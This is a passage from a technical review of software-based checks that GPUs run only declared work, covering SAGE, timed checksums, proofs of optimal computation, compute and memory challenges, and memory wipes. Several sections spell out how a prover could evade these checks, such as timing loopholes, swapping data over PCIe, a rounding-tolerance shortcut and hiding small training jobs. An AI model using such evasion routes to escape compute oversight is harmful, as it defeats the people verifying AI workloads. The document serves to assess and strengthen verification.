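If a faster program could compute the same checksum, the prover could use the time saved to hide an alteration, and ordinary programming tools leave plenty of room for a faster program. NVIDIA publishes little about the instructions its chips execute, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out their format from existing programs before they could write the checksum loop directly in machine code. Their loop ran about 230 per cent faster than the same loop translated by NVIDIA's software at its highest optimisation setting. If a verifier had used NVIDIA's translation as its reference, an attacker with the faster version would have had more than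 half of the run free for other work.

The loop also has to keep the whole chip busy, because an attacker can use any idle part without slowing the loop. SAGE runs 2,048 threads on every multiprocessor and gives each thread 32 registers, the chip's fastest storage, which uses all 65,536 of the multiprocessor's registers. Code that needs more registers has to use slower memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

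Waiting time is harder to eliminate. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, during which the thread would otherwise do nothing. But each multiprocessor holds up to 64 groups of threads and can advance four of them per cycle, so some groups can calculate while others wait. If a group spends *X* cycles calculating and *Y* cycles waiting, the chip stays fully busy as long as

*Y* ≤ *X* × (64 / 4 − 1) = 15*X*

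Covering a wait of 250 cycles therefore takes at least 17 cycles of calculation, which the shifts and additions in step 4 provide.

None of this proves that the program is the fastest possible. In their 2022 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues argued that nobody could optimise the calculation further, because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed. But even at peak speed, a shorter list of instructions might produce the same checksum sooner. The published version more cautiously acknowledges that long series of shifts may have mathematical shortcuts, like those known for some random number generators. It describes how the design breaks up the series with memory reads to keep such shortcuts from saving time. Seshadri and colleagues had already called a proof of optimality for Pioneer an open problem.

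### How much time one extra instruction costs

Ivanov and colleagues tested whether the verifier would detect the smallest possible alteration, one added instruction that does nothing. They first timed 100 runs of their best version unaltered, each with 100,000 rounds of a loop of 428 instructions. The mean was 0.4941 seconds and the standard deviation 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds, which they expect about 0.5 per cent of honest runs to exceed. With the added instruction, the mean rose to 0.4977 seconds and even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, so the verifier would have rejected the altered program.

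| Version of the checksum program | Instructions in the main loop | Mean run time | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time to check the answer (AMD server) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version, not self-modifying | 428 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| The same with one added instruction | 429 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
| Self-modifying | 8,342 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s |
| Self-modifying, with an added inner loop | 8,342 | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s |

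The preprint and the published version give the same figures. The test does not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can insert an instruction without a detectable delay. The fastest altered run was only 0.0002 seconds over the limit, which is 0.04 per cent of the run time and less than a quarter of the standard deviation of honest runs. Ivanov and colleagues do not report how much the altered runs varied. If the altered runs varied as much as the honest ones, about 7 in 100 would have passed.

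The slowdown probably also depends on where an attacker inserts the instruction. One more instruction in a loop of 428 is 0.23 per cent more work, which should add about 1.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 3.6 milliseconds, so the added instruction may have disturbed the careful ordering of the others. An instruction that added only 1.2 milliseconds would bring the mean to about 0.4953 seconds, inside the limit, and most such runs would pass. An attacker would look for the place where the instruction adds the least time, and Ivanov and colleagues report only one test of this kind.

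In SAGE's favour, an instruction that does nothing is useless to an attacker. A real attack would have to intercept memory reads, which takes several instructions each time, so it would probably cause a longer delay than the test suggests. The verifier can also make tampering easier to detect by running more rounds, because the delay from an added instruction grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random variation grows more slowly if it is independent from round to round. But ten times as many rounds would take the verifier ten times as long to check, or more than three and a half minutes on the AMD server.

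#### The self-modifying version

The program in the timed comparison did not use self-modifying code, which is the defence in step 5 against an attacker who runs a modified copy. Adding self-modifying code slowed the program to 75 per cent of the GPU's peak speed.

The cause is the instruction cache, a small memory where the GPU keeps instructions it has recently used. When the program changes one of its instructions in main memory, the cache still holds the old version, and the A100 has no command to clear it. Ivanov and colleagues therefore made the loop larger than the 128-kilobyte cache, so that each round pushes the old instructions out. The GPU then cannot load new instructions fast enough, and missing instructions caused 99 per cent of its stalls.

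A quarter of the chip's capacity is idle, which weakens the timing test because an added instruction might not lengthen the run at all. Even if it takes its full share of time, adding one instruction to a loop of 8,342 lengthens the run by only 0.012 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues accept that the large loop makes insertions harder to detect.

They restored the speed to 100 per cent of peak by adding an inner loop that repeats 5,000 times. But the run then took 12.4 seconds, and checking the answer took more than 8 minutes on the AMD server and 39 on the Intel one, which they consider impractical. No version they tested combines self-modification, full speed and a practical checking time. They suggest that GPU makers could solve this by adding a command to clear the instruction cache, which they expect would need little or no change to the hardware.

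### How much of its own code the program reads

Pseudo-random reads visit some locations repeatedly and may miss others. If a thread makes *r* reads from a region of *n* words, the probability that it never reads a given word is

(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*r*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*r*/*n*</sup>

In their preprint, Ivanov and colleagues give this probability as 0.082 for a million reads from 524,288 words, and call it negligible. The correct result is 0.148, so by the formula a change to a single word would escape detection about once in seven attempts. The surrounding text also mentions 100,000 rounds rather than a million. With 100,000 reads, the probability is 0.83.

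The published version raises the number of reads to 2,500,000 and correctly gives a probability of 0.0085. That many reads would fit the timed test if each of the 100,000 rounds contained 25. Each read would then have about 17 instructions to cover it, as the waiting-time formula requires. But 0.0085 is still not negligible if the thread is meant to detect any change, since it would miss nearly 4,500 of the 524,288 words in an average run.

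The size of the region is also unclear. The published version gives it as 524,288 bytes in one place and 524,288 four-byte words in another, which makes a large difference:

| Reads by one thread | Chance of missing a given word, region of 524,288 words | Chance of missing a given word, region of 524,288 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| 2,500,000 | 0.0085 | 0.000000005 |

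The mistake probably matters less in practice than these numbers imply, because the formula covers only one series of reads. According to the description of the design, each of the GPU's 221,184 threads has its own checksum and its own position in memory. If the threads read independently, another thread will almost certainly read any word that one misses. Even 216 separate series, one for each block of threads, would make 21.6 million reads in 100,000 rounds, and the chance that all of them miss a given word would be around one in a billion billion. An attacker would also usually have to change several words, and reading any of them even once would spoil the checksum.

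The checksum covers at most 2 megabytes on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, so it provides evidence about the checksum program but almost none about what else the operator has stored there.

### What the verifier has to assume

The GPU's clock speed matters more for the time limit than any other hardware detail the verifier has to know. If the clock ran 0.5 per cent slower than expected, the average honest run would exceed the limit. If an attacker could make the clock run 1 per cent faster, the program with the added instruction would usually pass.

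The verifier also has to be inside the same machine as the GPU, where the communication delay is short and nearly constant. Ivanov and colleagues therefore measure the delay once and leave it out of the comparison. This placement also helps against an attacker who forwards the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere, because forwarding takes time.

The assumed attacker changed between the two versions. The preprint allowed for an attacker with physical access to the server, but not one who attacks the GPU chip itself. The published version considers remote attackers who can change any software, and treats the hardware as known because the user or a trusted cloud provider manages it. SAGE, like signed attestation, is therefore better suited to a customer who trusts the provider than to an inspector who does not.

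#### The gap between the check and the job

A timed test covers only the period in which it runs, so an attacker might take over between the checksum and the job. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. SAGE closes the first part of the gap by having the checksum program start the user's program directly.

But the user's program may not fill the GPU as the checksum program does, and other code could then use the idle parts. In the preprint, the checksum program would keep the resources the user's program did not need. The published version instead requires users to write programs that occupy the whole GPU. Many declared jobs, such as running a language model for a single user, could not meet this requirement.

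The protection ends when the user's program ends. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the user no longer cares by then, and can repeat the check before the next job. A customer with a single calculation might well agree, but an inspector who wants to rule out undeclared work also cares what the GPU does for the rest of the day. A half-second check every hour would cover about one part in 7,000 of the GPU's time. More frequent checks would cover more of it, but the GPU cannot do declared work during a check that fills the chip.

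### Criticisms of the early schemes

Jakobsson (2018), in *Secure Remote Attestation*, recounts the most damaging criticism, that a malicious program could compute the legitimate program's checksum without the delay that the early schemes relied on. This attack defeated every scheme then available for processors with separate instruction and data caches. Other researchers responded with self-modifying code. SAGE later adopted this defence, which reduced its speed by a quarter.

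Jakobsson proposes to avoid self-modification by making the checksum program fill the processor's second-level cache. Any substituted code then pushes part of the program out into slower memory. He estimates that about 4,000 reads from that memory would delay the answer by half a millisecond, roughly twice the usual variation in delay on a local network.

Another criticism, made in *Conqueror* by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, is that Pioneer does not account for an attacker who controls a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath an operating system and controls what that system can see of the hardware. SAGE's threat model includes such an attacker.

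Doku and Dinda (2025) object more generally in *TrustCheckpoints* that SWATT and Pioneer rely on rules of thumb, with no proven limit on how much extra work an attacker can hide. Better engineering cannot fully answer this objection, because failing to find a faster program does not show that none exists.

### Proving that no faster program exists

In *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, Gligor and Woo (2019) look for a challenge that a real program can solve in provably the shortest possible time. They explain that the usual results in computer science do not help, because the proven minimum time for a task may be shorter than any known program takes. If the verifier used that minimum as its limit, every honest run would fail, and if it used the time of the best known program, it could not rule out a faster one.

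The same applies to memory. If the program and its working data take up the least possible space, and the rest of memory holds input to the calculation, an attacker can't store extra code without losing part of the input or taking longer. The proof therefore has to cover time and memory together.

Their task is to evaluate a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the contents of memory. If the memory holds the words *v*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>*d*</sub>, the answer is

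*H* = Σ (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊕ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *x*<sup>*i*</sup> mod *p*

Here *p* is a prime number, *x* is a random number from the verifier, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or. The values *s*<sub>*i*</sub> are computed from *k* more random numbers from the verifier, and they look independent to anyone who knows fewer than *k* of them. The random values ensure that every word affects the calculation, even if much of the memory is zeros.

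The fastest way to evaluate the polynomial is Horner's rule, which avoids computing the powers of *x* separately. For example, it rewrites 2*x*<sup>3</sup> + 3*x*<sup>2</sup> + 5*x* + 7 as ((2*x* + 3)*x* + 5)*x* + 7, which takes three multiplications and three additions. Mathematicians already knew that no method beats Horner's rule in ordinary arithmetic, but shortcuts can exist in arithmetic modulo a prime. Gligor and Woo prove that even then, Horner's rule is the only optimal method if a program has to minimise time and memory at once.

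The proof applies to a model computer with a general instruction set, caches and several processors, which they consider the closest model to a real machine. According to Doku and Dinda, any correct evaluation in this model needs at least *k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* clock cycles, where *d* is the number of words of memory that the verifier checks, except with a probability of at most 3/*p*. With *k* = 64, the largest value that Gligor and Woo report as practical, the minimum is 86 words of memory in total and 2,280 cycles per word checked.

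Gligor and Woo use "unconditionally" to mean that the result does not depend on secret keys, trusted hardware or any limit on the attacker's computing power. The verifier must still be local and have a source of true random numbers and a correct specification of every device in the machine.

Gligor and Woo also extend the time-of-check to time-of-use problem to machines with several devices. If the verifier tests the devices one after another, a device still waiting for its test can corrupt one that has already passed, then remove the evidence before its own turn. So no test can end before all the others have started. The tests must also start at nearly the same time and finish at nearly the same time, so that no device has time to help another with its calculation. On an AI server, the verifier would have to test all the GPUs, network cards and other controllers together.

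Nobody has extended the proof to GPUs. Ivanov and colleagues mention this as future work, but the lack of public documentation on NVIDIA's GPU instructions would make it difficult. Each step of Horner's rule also needs the previous step's result, so a GPU would have to work on thousands of these chains at once to keep its cores in use.

#### TrustCheckpoints

Doku and Dinda built a version of this challenge for real hardware, the RockPro64 single-board computer. They used one of its ARM Cortex-A53 cores, which are common in embedded devices. The board first restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of its memory in a known good state. It then evaluates the polynomial over the chip's 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in a pseudo-random order. To survive, malicious code has to stay somewhere in this memory, but the calculation needs the original contents of every location. The attacker has to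 keep swapping the code and the original contents through slower memory, and each swap adds a delay. A small external computer measures the total time.

They ran the honest program 50 times. It took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds, or 0.002 per cent of the run time. The corresponding figure for SAGE is 0.18 per cent. They then simulated an attacker who has to swap a single word in each pass. Using the computer's main memory for the swap added about 4,000 microseconds in total. Using a faster type of memory added about 1,000 microseconds, which is still more than five standard deviations.

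Three statistical tests detected every simulated attack. Two of them raised no false alarms, and the third raised them in 9 per cent of honest runs when it was set to detect the faster swap. These rates are probably optimistic because they come from the same small set of runs that defined normal behaviour.

A single pass over all 4 gigabytes of the computer's main memory took about 28 minutes. Doku and Dinda therefore suggest checking the fast memory first. Code stored there, along with a hash of the saved checkpoint, can then check the rest of the memory more quickly by using that hash.

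Doku and Dinda describe the system as unconditional, but only in the sense that it assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power and relies on no secrets. The verifier must still physically possess the device and have reference times from a trusted device of the same kind, and nobody may have modified the hardware. Other components that can write to memory must be trustworthy or switched off. Doku and Dinda argue from the structure of the calculation that their code is the fastest possible on the Cortex-A53, but the formal proof covers only the model computer.

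They also had to control the test conditions. They recommend fixing the processor's clock speed, adding a heatsink or fan, letting the processor cool down first, and measuring new reference times whenever the power supply, cooling or firmware changes. They think reliable timing will ultimately need some hardware support, including a way to lock the clock from outside and a connection to the verifier whose delay varies by less than a microsecond.

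## Challenges that fill a chip's processors or memory

A checksum program keeps the whole chip busy so that nobody can alter the program without delaying it. A verifier can look for undeclared work in the same way, by sending a challenge that needs all of the chip's arithmetic units or most of its memory. A prover that is using some of that capacity for something else will answer late. The verifier no longer has to show that the program is unaltered, but it still has to know how quickly the fastest possible program would complete the challenge.

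Monfared and colleagues built four challenges of this kind and tried them on two NVIDIA GPUs, the small T4 and the much larger H100.

| Challenge | What the chip does | How the verifier checks the answer | What it mainly loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until one gives a small enough hash | Computes one hash | General-purpose units and memory |
| Delay function | Squares large numbers many times in a row | Checks a short proof | General-purpose units |
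| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies random matrices until a product has a small enough hash | Tests the product with random vectors | Tensor cores |
| Residency test | Hashes a large block of stored data with a new nonce | Compares the hash with its own calculation | HBM |

A prover can pause undeclared work when a challenge arrives and resume it afterwards, so the three challenges that load the processors have to run almost continuously. Memory is harder to free at short notice, because the prover has to move the hidden data out and the challenge data back in. The residency test can therefore run occasionally and without warning.

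### Hash puzzles

Hash puzzles have long been proposed as a defence against junk email. Abadi and colleagues (2005) describe a scheme in which the sender attaches the result of a calculation that takes at least several seconds, and the recipient can check it in about a millisecond. The delay is small for someone sending one message, but sending a million would take millions of seconds of computing time.

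In the GPU version, the verifier sends a new random number and a timestamp for each puzzle. The GPU hashes them together with one trial input after another until a hash falls below a target. If hashes ranged from 0 to 999,999 and the target were 100, about one try in 10,000 would succeed.

The time to a solution depends on luck. If the chip makes *R* tries per second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the mean time is 1 / (*Rp*), and the chance that a solution takes longer than *t* is

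P(*T* > *t*) = e<sup>−*Rpt*</sup>

An honest chip therefore takes more than twice the mean time on 14 per cent of puzzles and more than three times the mean on 5 per cent. One late answer is very weak evidence, so the verifier has to average over many puzzles.

Monfared and colleagues use Argon2id, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory, set to use about 1 MB per attempt. Thousands of parallel attempts then occupy gigabytes of the GPU's memory, and specialised hashing chips with little memory lose much of their advantage. Blocki and Smearsoll (2025) write in *Memory-Hard Proofs of Work* that earlier attempts to define memory-hard puzzles lacked a formal security proof and were vulnerable to attacks. Their own construction has a proof, but Monfared and colleagues tested a different design.

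The 1,000 solution times measured on the T4 followed the expected distribution. Puzzles took somewhat longer to solve when the GPU was also running TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights, occupying 2 GB), and longer still when it was running Qwen2.5-7B (occupying 9 GB). The paper shows these results in charts but gives no averages.

The verifier can also adjust the difficulty so that the puzzles occupy a chosen share of the chip. If the declared job leaves 30 per cent of the chip's capacity spare, the verifier could demand solutions at a rate that uses it up. Any further work would then slow either the puzzles or the declared job. The disadvantage is that the prover has to use electricity on calculations nobody needs.

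### Delay functions

More processors solve a hash puzzle sooner. A verifiable delay function removes this advantage by making each step depend on the previous one. The GPU starts with a number *g*, squares it *T* times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by a large number *N*:

*y* = *g*<sup>2<sup>*T*</sup></sup> mod *N*

Anyone who knows the two prime factors of *N* can take a shortcut. For example, with *N* = 77, *g* = 4 and *T* = 5, squaring step by step modulo 77 gives 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that the powers of 4 modulo 77 repeat every 15 powers. The exponent is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15, so the answer is 4<sup>2</sup> = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from *N*, so the prover has to do all the squarings.

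The verifier does not need the shortcut either, because the prover adds a short proof. Both sides derive a prime *q* from a hash of the inputs, and the prover computes π = *g*<sup>⌊2<sup>*T*</sup>/*q*⌋</sup> mod *N*. The verifier finds the remainder *r* of 2<sup>*T*</sup> on division by *q* and checks that

π<sup>*q*</sup> × *g*<sup>*r*</sup> = *y* (mod *N*)

The equation holds because *q* times the rounded quotient, plus the remainder, equals 2<sup>*T*</sup>. The check uses only small exponents, so it takes little computation even when *T* is in the millions.

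A single chain of squarings would leave most of the GPU idle, so Monfared and colleagues ran many at once. Running 256 chains of about a million squarings each on the T4 took 5.216 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds, or 0.35 per cent of the mean. Doubling the length of the chains raised the mean to 10.278 seconds, and doubling the length again raised it to 20.359 seconds. Because these times vary so little, one late answer is far stronger evidence against the declaration than it would be with a hash puzzle.

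The challenge needs enough chains to fill the chip. Total throughput rose quickly with the number of chains and then levelled off, after which more chains only lengthened the run. Below that point, other work could use the idle units without delaying the answer. Even above it, the squarings leave the tensor cores free, although a hidden job there would still compete for schedulers and memory.

IETF's *PoSME* (2026), a draft specification for proving where digital content came from, combines sequential steps with memory accesses. Its proof would show that one device carried out a given number of steps over a period of time, but not what kind of content anyone produced during that period. Similarly, a delay function run on a GPU is evidence only about its own squarings.

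### Matrix puzzles

Language models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, so a challenge aimed at hidden training should load those units too. In the matrix puzzle, the GPU derives two random matrices from the verifier's input, multiplies them, and hashes the product together with the input. If the hash is too large, the GPU derives two new matrices and tries again. At difficulty *d*, each attempt succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, so the GPU needs 2<sup>*d*</sup> multiplications on average.

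The verifier can check a product without repeating the multiplication by using Freivalds' algorithm. It picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only multiplications of a matrix by a vector. For example, the product of

*A* = (1 2; 3 4) and *B* = (5 6; 7 8)

is *C* = (19 22; 43 50), where a semicolon separates the rows. With *r* = (1, 1), both sides of the comparison are (41, 93). If the prover had given 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would be (41, 94) and the verifier would notice. With *r* = (1, 0) it would not, since this vector ignores the second column. Each round exposes a wrong product with a probability of at least one half, so *k* rounds miss it with a probability of at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, which gives 1 in 32.

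For matrices with *n* rows, five rounds of the check need about 15*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, whereas the full product needs *n*<sup>3</sup>. With 32,768 rows, the check takes about 2,200 times less arithmetic. But the prover has to send the verifier the whole product, which at 32 bits per number is 4.3 GB, a lot for one puzzle. If the prover sends only a hash of the product, the verifier has to repeat the multiplication and reproduce the rounding exactly.

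#### A loophole in the rounding tolerance

Freivalds' algorithm works in exact arithmetic, but tensor cores usually round. Monfared and colleagues therefore suggest either accepting small differences or using exact arithmetic modulo a prime. If small differences were accepted, a prover could skip nearly all of the multiplications by computing a single product and repeatedly changing the last digits of one entry until the hash fell below the target. The altered product would still be within the tolerance. Exact arithmetic mostly prevents this, because a prover who alters one entry would pass five rounds of the algorithm only once in 32 attempts.

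#### Times that do not fit the stated size

On the H100, the mean solution time was 0.238 seconds at difficulty 8 and 1.321 seconds at difficulty 10, over 100 puzzles each. The paper lists the matrices as having 32,768 rows, but this cannot be right if difficulty has the meaning defined above, because the 256 multiplications expected at difficulty 8 would take about 18 seconds at the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second. With 8,192 rows, an example size used elsewhere in the paper, they would take about 0.28 seconds, which roughly matches the measured time. A verifier would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the published times as a reference.

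### How much a language model delays the answer

Monfared and colleagues ran the delay function and the matrix puzzle alongside several language models. The table gives the mean times and how much longer they were than on an otherwise idle GPU.

| Model on the same GPU | Memory it occupied | Delay function, T4 | Matrix puzzle, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.13 s | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama | 2 GB | 6.87 s (+34%) | 3.00 s (+33%) |
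| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 9.25 s (+80%) | 3.80 s (+68%) |
| Llama-2 | 12 GB | 6.04 s (+18%) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | Not tested | 4.69 s (+107%) |

All the models slowed the delay function by many times more than the 0.35 per cent by which honest runs varied. But the delay is a poor guide to the size of the model. Of the three models on the T4, Llama-2 occupied the most memory and slowed the delay function the least. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models rely mainly on tensor cores and others on general-purpose units, depending on the software. A prover might therefore hide a job from one type of challenge by moving it to units that the challenge does not use.

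The baseline time for the matrix puzzle is 2.26 seconds, but it was 1.32 seconds in the earlier experiment at the same difficulty and stated matrix size. The plotted times also lie close to their means, whereas more than a third of truly random puzzles with a mean of 2.26 seconds would finish in under a second. These runs may have used a fixed number of multiplications. If so, the puzzle is unnecessary, and a verifier could get steadier times by asking for a fixed series of products.

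More importantly, the trials compare a GPU running a language model with an idle one, but an inspector would usually have to tell whether a GPU running a declared model is also running something else. In some cases, running one model already doubles the time the GPU takes to answer a challenge, and this effect presumably changes with the number of users. Nobody has measured how detectable a second job would be under these conditions. The trials also relied on the GPU's own timing functions, which a dishonest operator could falsify.

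The three processor challenges also use substantial resources. In ten-minute trials with language models running throughout, each challenge raised the power draw, took up GPU memory and noticeably reduced tokens per second. The hash puzzle needed more working memory than the delay function or the matrix puzzle. The paper shows these effects in charts and describes them only in general terms.

### The residency test

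The residency test avoids most of these running costs by checking whether given data is still in the GPU's own memory. It works as follows:

1. The verifier has the prover store a large block of random data in HBM. Random data cannot be compressed, so it takes up its full size.
2. After a random wait, the verifier sends a set of new nonces.
3. The GPU masks the stored data with values that depend on the nonces, then runs many copies of Argon2id on it. The result of each read determines where the next one goes.
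4. The GPU combines the results into one hash and returns it.
5. The verifier compares the hash with its own calculation and checks the time.

For the last step, the verifier needs its own copy of the data or a way to regenerate it. The mask can also depend on the chip's rounding fingerprint, though Monfared and colleagues do not consider this a secure way to tie the test to a chip.

A prover that wants the HBM for something else could keep the challenge data in the host's memory, which the GPU can reach only over the slower PCIe link. In 550 measurements on an H100 with 60 GB of challenge data, the times for data in HBM and data in host memory differed by more than 350 milliseconds, and Monfared and colleagues call the two cases trivial to distinguish. The difference remained clear over a network with a delay of about 25 milliseconds.

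#### Comparing the gap with the hardware

The gap should roughly equal the time it takes to move the data over the PCIe link. The H100's link has a nominal speed of about 64 GB per second in each direction, while the SXM version's HBM delivers 3,350 GB per second.

| Data read | From HBM | Over PCIe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GB | 18 ms | 938 ms | 920 ms |
| 23 GB | 7 ms | 359 ms | 352 ms |
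| 6 GB | 2 ms | 94 ms | 92 ms |

By this calculation, the gap should have been at least 920 milliseconds, since small random reads rarely reach the link's full speed. The figure of "more than 350 milliseconds" may be the gap between the slowest fast run and the fastest slow run, with the averages further apart. If the typical gap really was around 350 milliseconds, the GPU could have read at most about 23 of the 60 GB over the link. The challenge would then be less thorough than described, since the masking step is supposed to go through all of the data.

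The difference matters if a prover moves only part of the data. Moving a tenth, or 6 GB, would free enough HBM for a language model with 3 billion 16-bit weights. The answer should then be about 92 milliseconds late if the test reads everything, but scaling down the measured gap gives only 35 milliseconds. Either delay might be detectable, but only if the timing of honest answers varies by much less than the delay, and the paper shows that spread only in charts.

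A careful prover could probably shorten the delay. The PCIe link can carry data while the GPU is calculating, so the GPU could work on the 54 GB it still has while it fetches the rest. Judging by the plotted times, an honest answer seems to take about 200 milliseconds, which is long enough to bring back 6 GB. Argon2id makes this harder because its reads are unpredictable and may hit the missing data at any moment. But the masking step comes first and goes through the data in a fixed order, so the prover could leave the missing part until last.

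#### Small models that the test overlooks

Monfared and colleagues repeated the residency test alongside three language models. According to the paper, their H100 had 96 GB of memory, more than the 80 GB of the SXM version. The 60 GB of challenge data left 36 GB free, which was enough for TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B. Only Qwen2.5-72B, which needs 48 GB, pushed at least 12 GB of the challenge data into the host's memory and caused a clear delay.

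So the residency test can detect a hidden job only if the job needs more than the remaining 36 GB of memory. A smaller job can use all of the chip's arithmetic units between challenges, and 36 GB is enough to train a small model. Adding processor challenges would narrow this gap but bring back their drawbacks.

#### When the challenges arrive

The experiments drew the wait between challenges at random from 0 to 120 seconds, with every length equally likely. Monfared and colleagues saw no practical advantage in other distributions, but this one slightly helps a cheating prover, because a new challenge is least likely just after the last one. The prover could use the memory for the first 12 seconds after each challenge and then restore the data, which takes about one second over PCIe. Since the average wait is 60 seconds, it could use the memory for almost a fifth of the time, with only a 10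 per cent chance that any given challenge would arrive while the data was missing.

Repeated challenges make this strategy less likely to succeed. About 60 challenges arrive per hour, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming at a bad moment, so the chance that none does in an hour is 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or 0.2 per cent. This assumes that the verifier recognises every late answer as cheating. Monfared and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed violations for any of the four challenges.

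### Memory-exhaustion protocols

There is no proof that a prover must hold the data to pass the residency test. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification*, a research note posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, tries to work out what such a proof would need. The note calls the general method a memory-exhaustion protocol. The protocol should expose any computation outside a permitted set with at least 99 per cent probability, never accuse an honest prover, and at most double the time and memory of the declared job, apart from a fixed start-up overhead.

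The simplest case is a computer that should be doing nothing. The verifier fills 99 per cent of the computer's memory with random bits and asks for them back at the end, which leaves only 1 per cent for anything else. But at an assumed speed of 0.1 GB per second between the verifier and an H100, sending 99 GB would take more than 15 minutes in each direction.

A timed version replaces the transfer with a calculation. The verifier sends a short seed, and the prover uses a deliberately slow function to expand it into a long string of bits, which it stores. The verifier then keeps sending new seeds. The prover expands each one into a second string with a fast function, multiplies the two strings bit by bit, and returns whether the sum of the products is odd or even. If the stored bits were 1011 and the new ones 1101, the products would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the answer would be "even". Each stored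 bit has a 50% chance of affecting the answer, so the prover cannot know which ones it could discard.

A prover that has deleted part of the string has to recompute it with the slow function. The verifier accepts answers that take up to twice the honest time, so the protocol needs

2*t*<sub>honest</sub> < *t*<sub>cheat</sub>

where *t*<sub>cheat</sub> is the time to recompute the smallest deletion that the verifier cares about. A guess is right half of the time, so one answer proves little, but the chance of guessing ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

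The note spaces the seeds as closely as the connection allows and assumes that an honest answer takes as long as sending a seed. Its figures for the H100 do not fit this assumption, which its author admits is arbitrary. Sending a 100-bit seed at 0.1 GB per second takes about an eighth of a microsecond, but reading 99 GB from HBM takes about 31 milliseconds. The slow function would therefore have to make recomputation take more than 62 milliseconds, and longer still if expanding the seeds takes more time than reading the memory.

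#### Help from the disk and the CPU

A real server also has a disk and a CPU, so the prover could keep part of the string on disk and load it when a seed arrives. The author assumes that the disk delivers 10 GB per second, so loading 1 per cent of a 100 GB memory would take a tenth of a second. This would be too slow if honest answers took 31 milliseconds, but every extra tenth of a second in the time limit lets the prover move another gigabyte out of the GPU. The author thinks this problem can probably be solved.

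The author is more concerned that the CPU might take over part of the work, because multiplying two strings bit by bit takes little arithmetic for each byte read, so the GPU has no large advantage. Matrix multiplication would suit the GPU better, but the note does not work out how to design such a version or whether the existing one works on an H100.

Filling memory with data has a subtler weakness. A prover could use the filled memory as working space and restore the original contents before the next challenge, a technique called catalytic computation. The author suspects it is not very useful to a cheat, and the protocol allows it.

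For jobs other than doing nothing, the author sketches a scheme in which the prover runs a program on encrypted memory without being able to see how the program works. The required cryptography would currently slow the job enormously. The author describes the analysis as very non-rigorous and plausibly false, and warns that major errors are fairly likely. The author also doubts that software is the right approach, and suggests putting the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together. The inequality is useful for stating what a memory challenge has to achieve, but the author has not shown that any protocol achieves it on real hardware.

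### Wiping a cluster's memory

Engineers have come closer to a working system for a related task, proving that a machine has erased everything it held. A training run has to keep its weights from one step to the next, so a complete wipe would stop a hidden one unless the prover had saved a copy elsewhere. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a performance analysis from Amodo, describes a proof of secure erasure in which the prover overwrites all its memory with known values and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations.

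The verifier could send the values. But a rack of servers may hold 500 TB, which takes two to three hours over a connection of 400 gigabits per second. Amodo's system instead computes the values on the machine from a short seed. Each value, called a label, is a hash of its own number and several earlier labels:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*<sub>1</sub>), …, *L*(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>))

A cheat could delete some labels and recompute them on request. The system prevents this by storing only labels that are slow to recompute from the other stored ones. If γ is the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild a missing label, and *q* is the number that the prover can compute before the time limit, the condition is

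*q* < γ

samdorey assumes a round trip of 1 millisecond between verifier and prover. The test server's CPU computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so *q* was 40,900, and the system used the next power of two, 65,536, for γ. A prover that could hash 1.6 times as fast, or a verifier that had to allow 1.6 milliseconds, would break the condition. The system uses different hash functions for the CPU's memory and the GPU's, each suited to its own processor, so that neither can easily help the other to cheat.

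A verifier can detect missing labels quickly by asking random questions. If the prover has kept a tenth of its memory for something else, 44 questions give a 99 per cent chance of hitting the missing part. If it has kept a hundredth, the verifier needs about 460 questions for the same chance. The verifier can compute the answers in advance, so the questions need not take long.

#### How long a wipe takes

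Most of the machine's time goes to computing labels that it then discards because they are too easy to rebuild. Filling 130 GiB from a single graph of labels would require 9.1 trillion hashes to store 4.4 billion labels, which would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections, each with its own graph, reduces the number of discarded labels and lets the processors work on many sections at once. From measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that wiping the memory of one GB200 compute tray, a newer and larger unit, would take 43 minutes. This estimate corrects an error in an earlier version of the analysis, which had counted labels that were too easy to recompute.

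The 43 minutes don't include the time needed to fill the disks. A test drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second over a full terabyte. At that speed, filling the 15 TB of disk space in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

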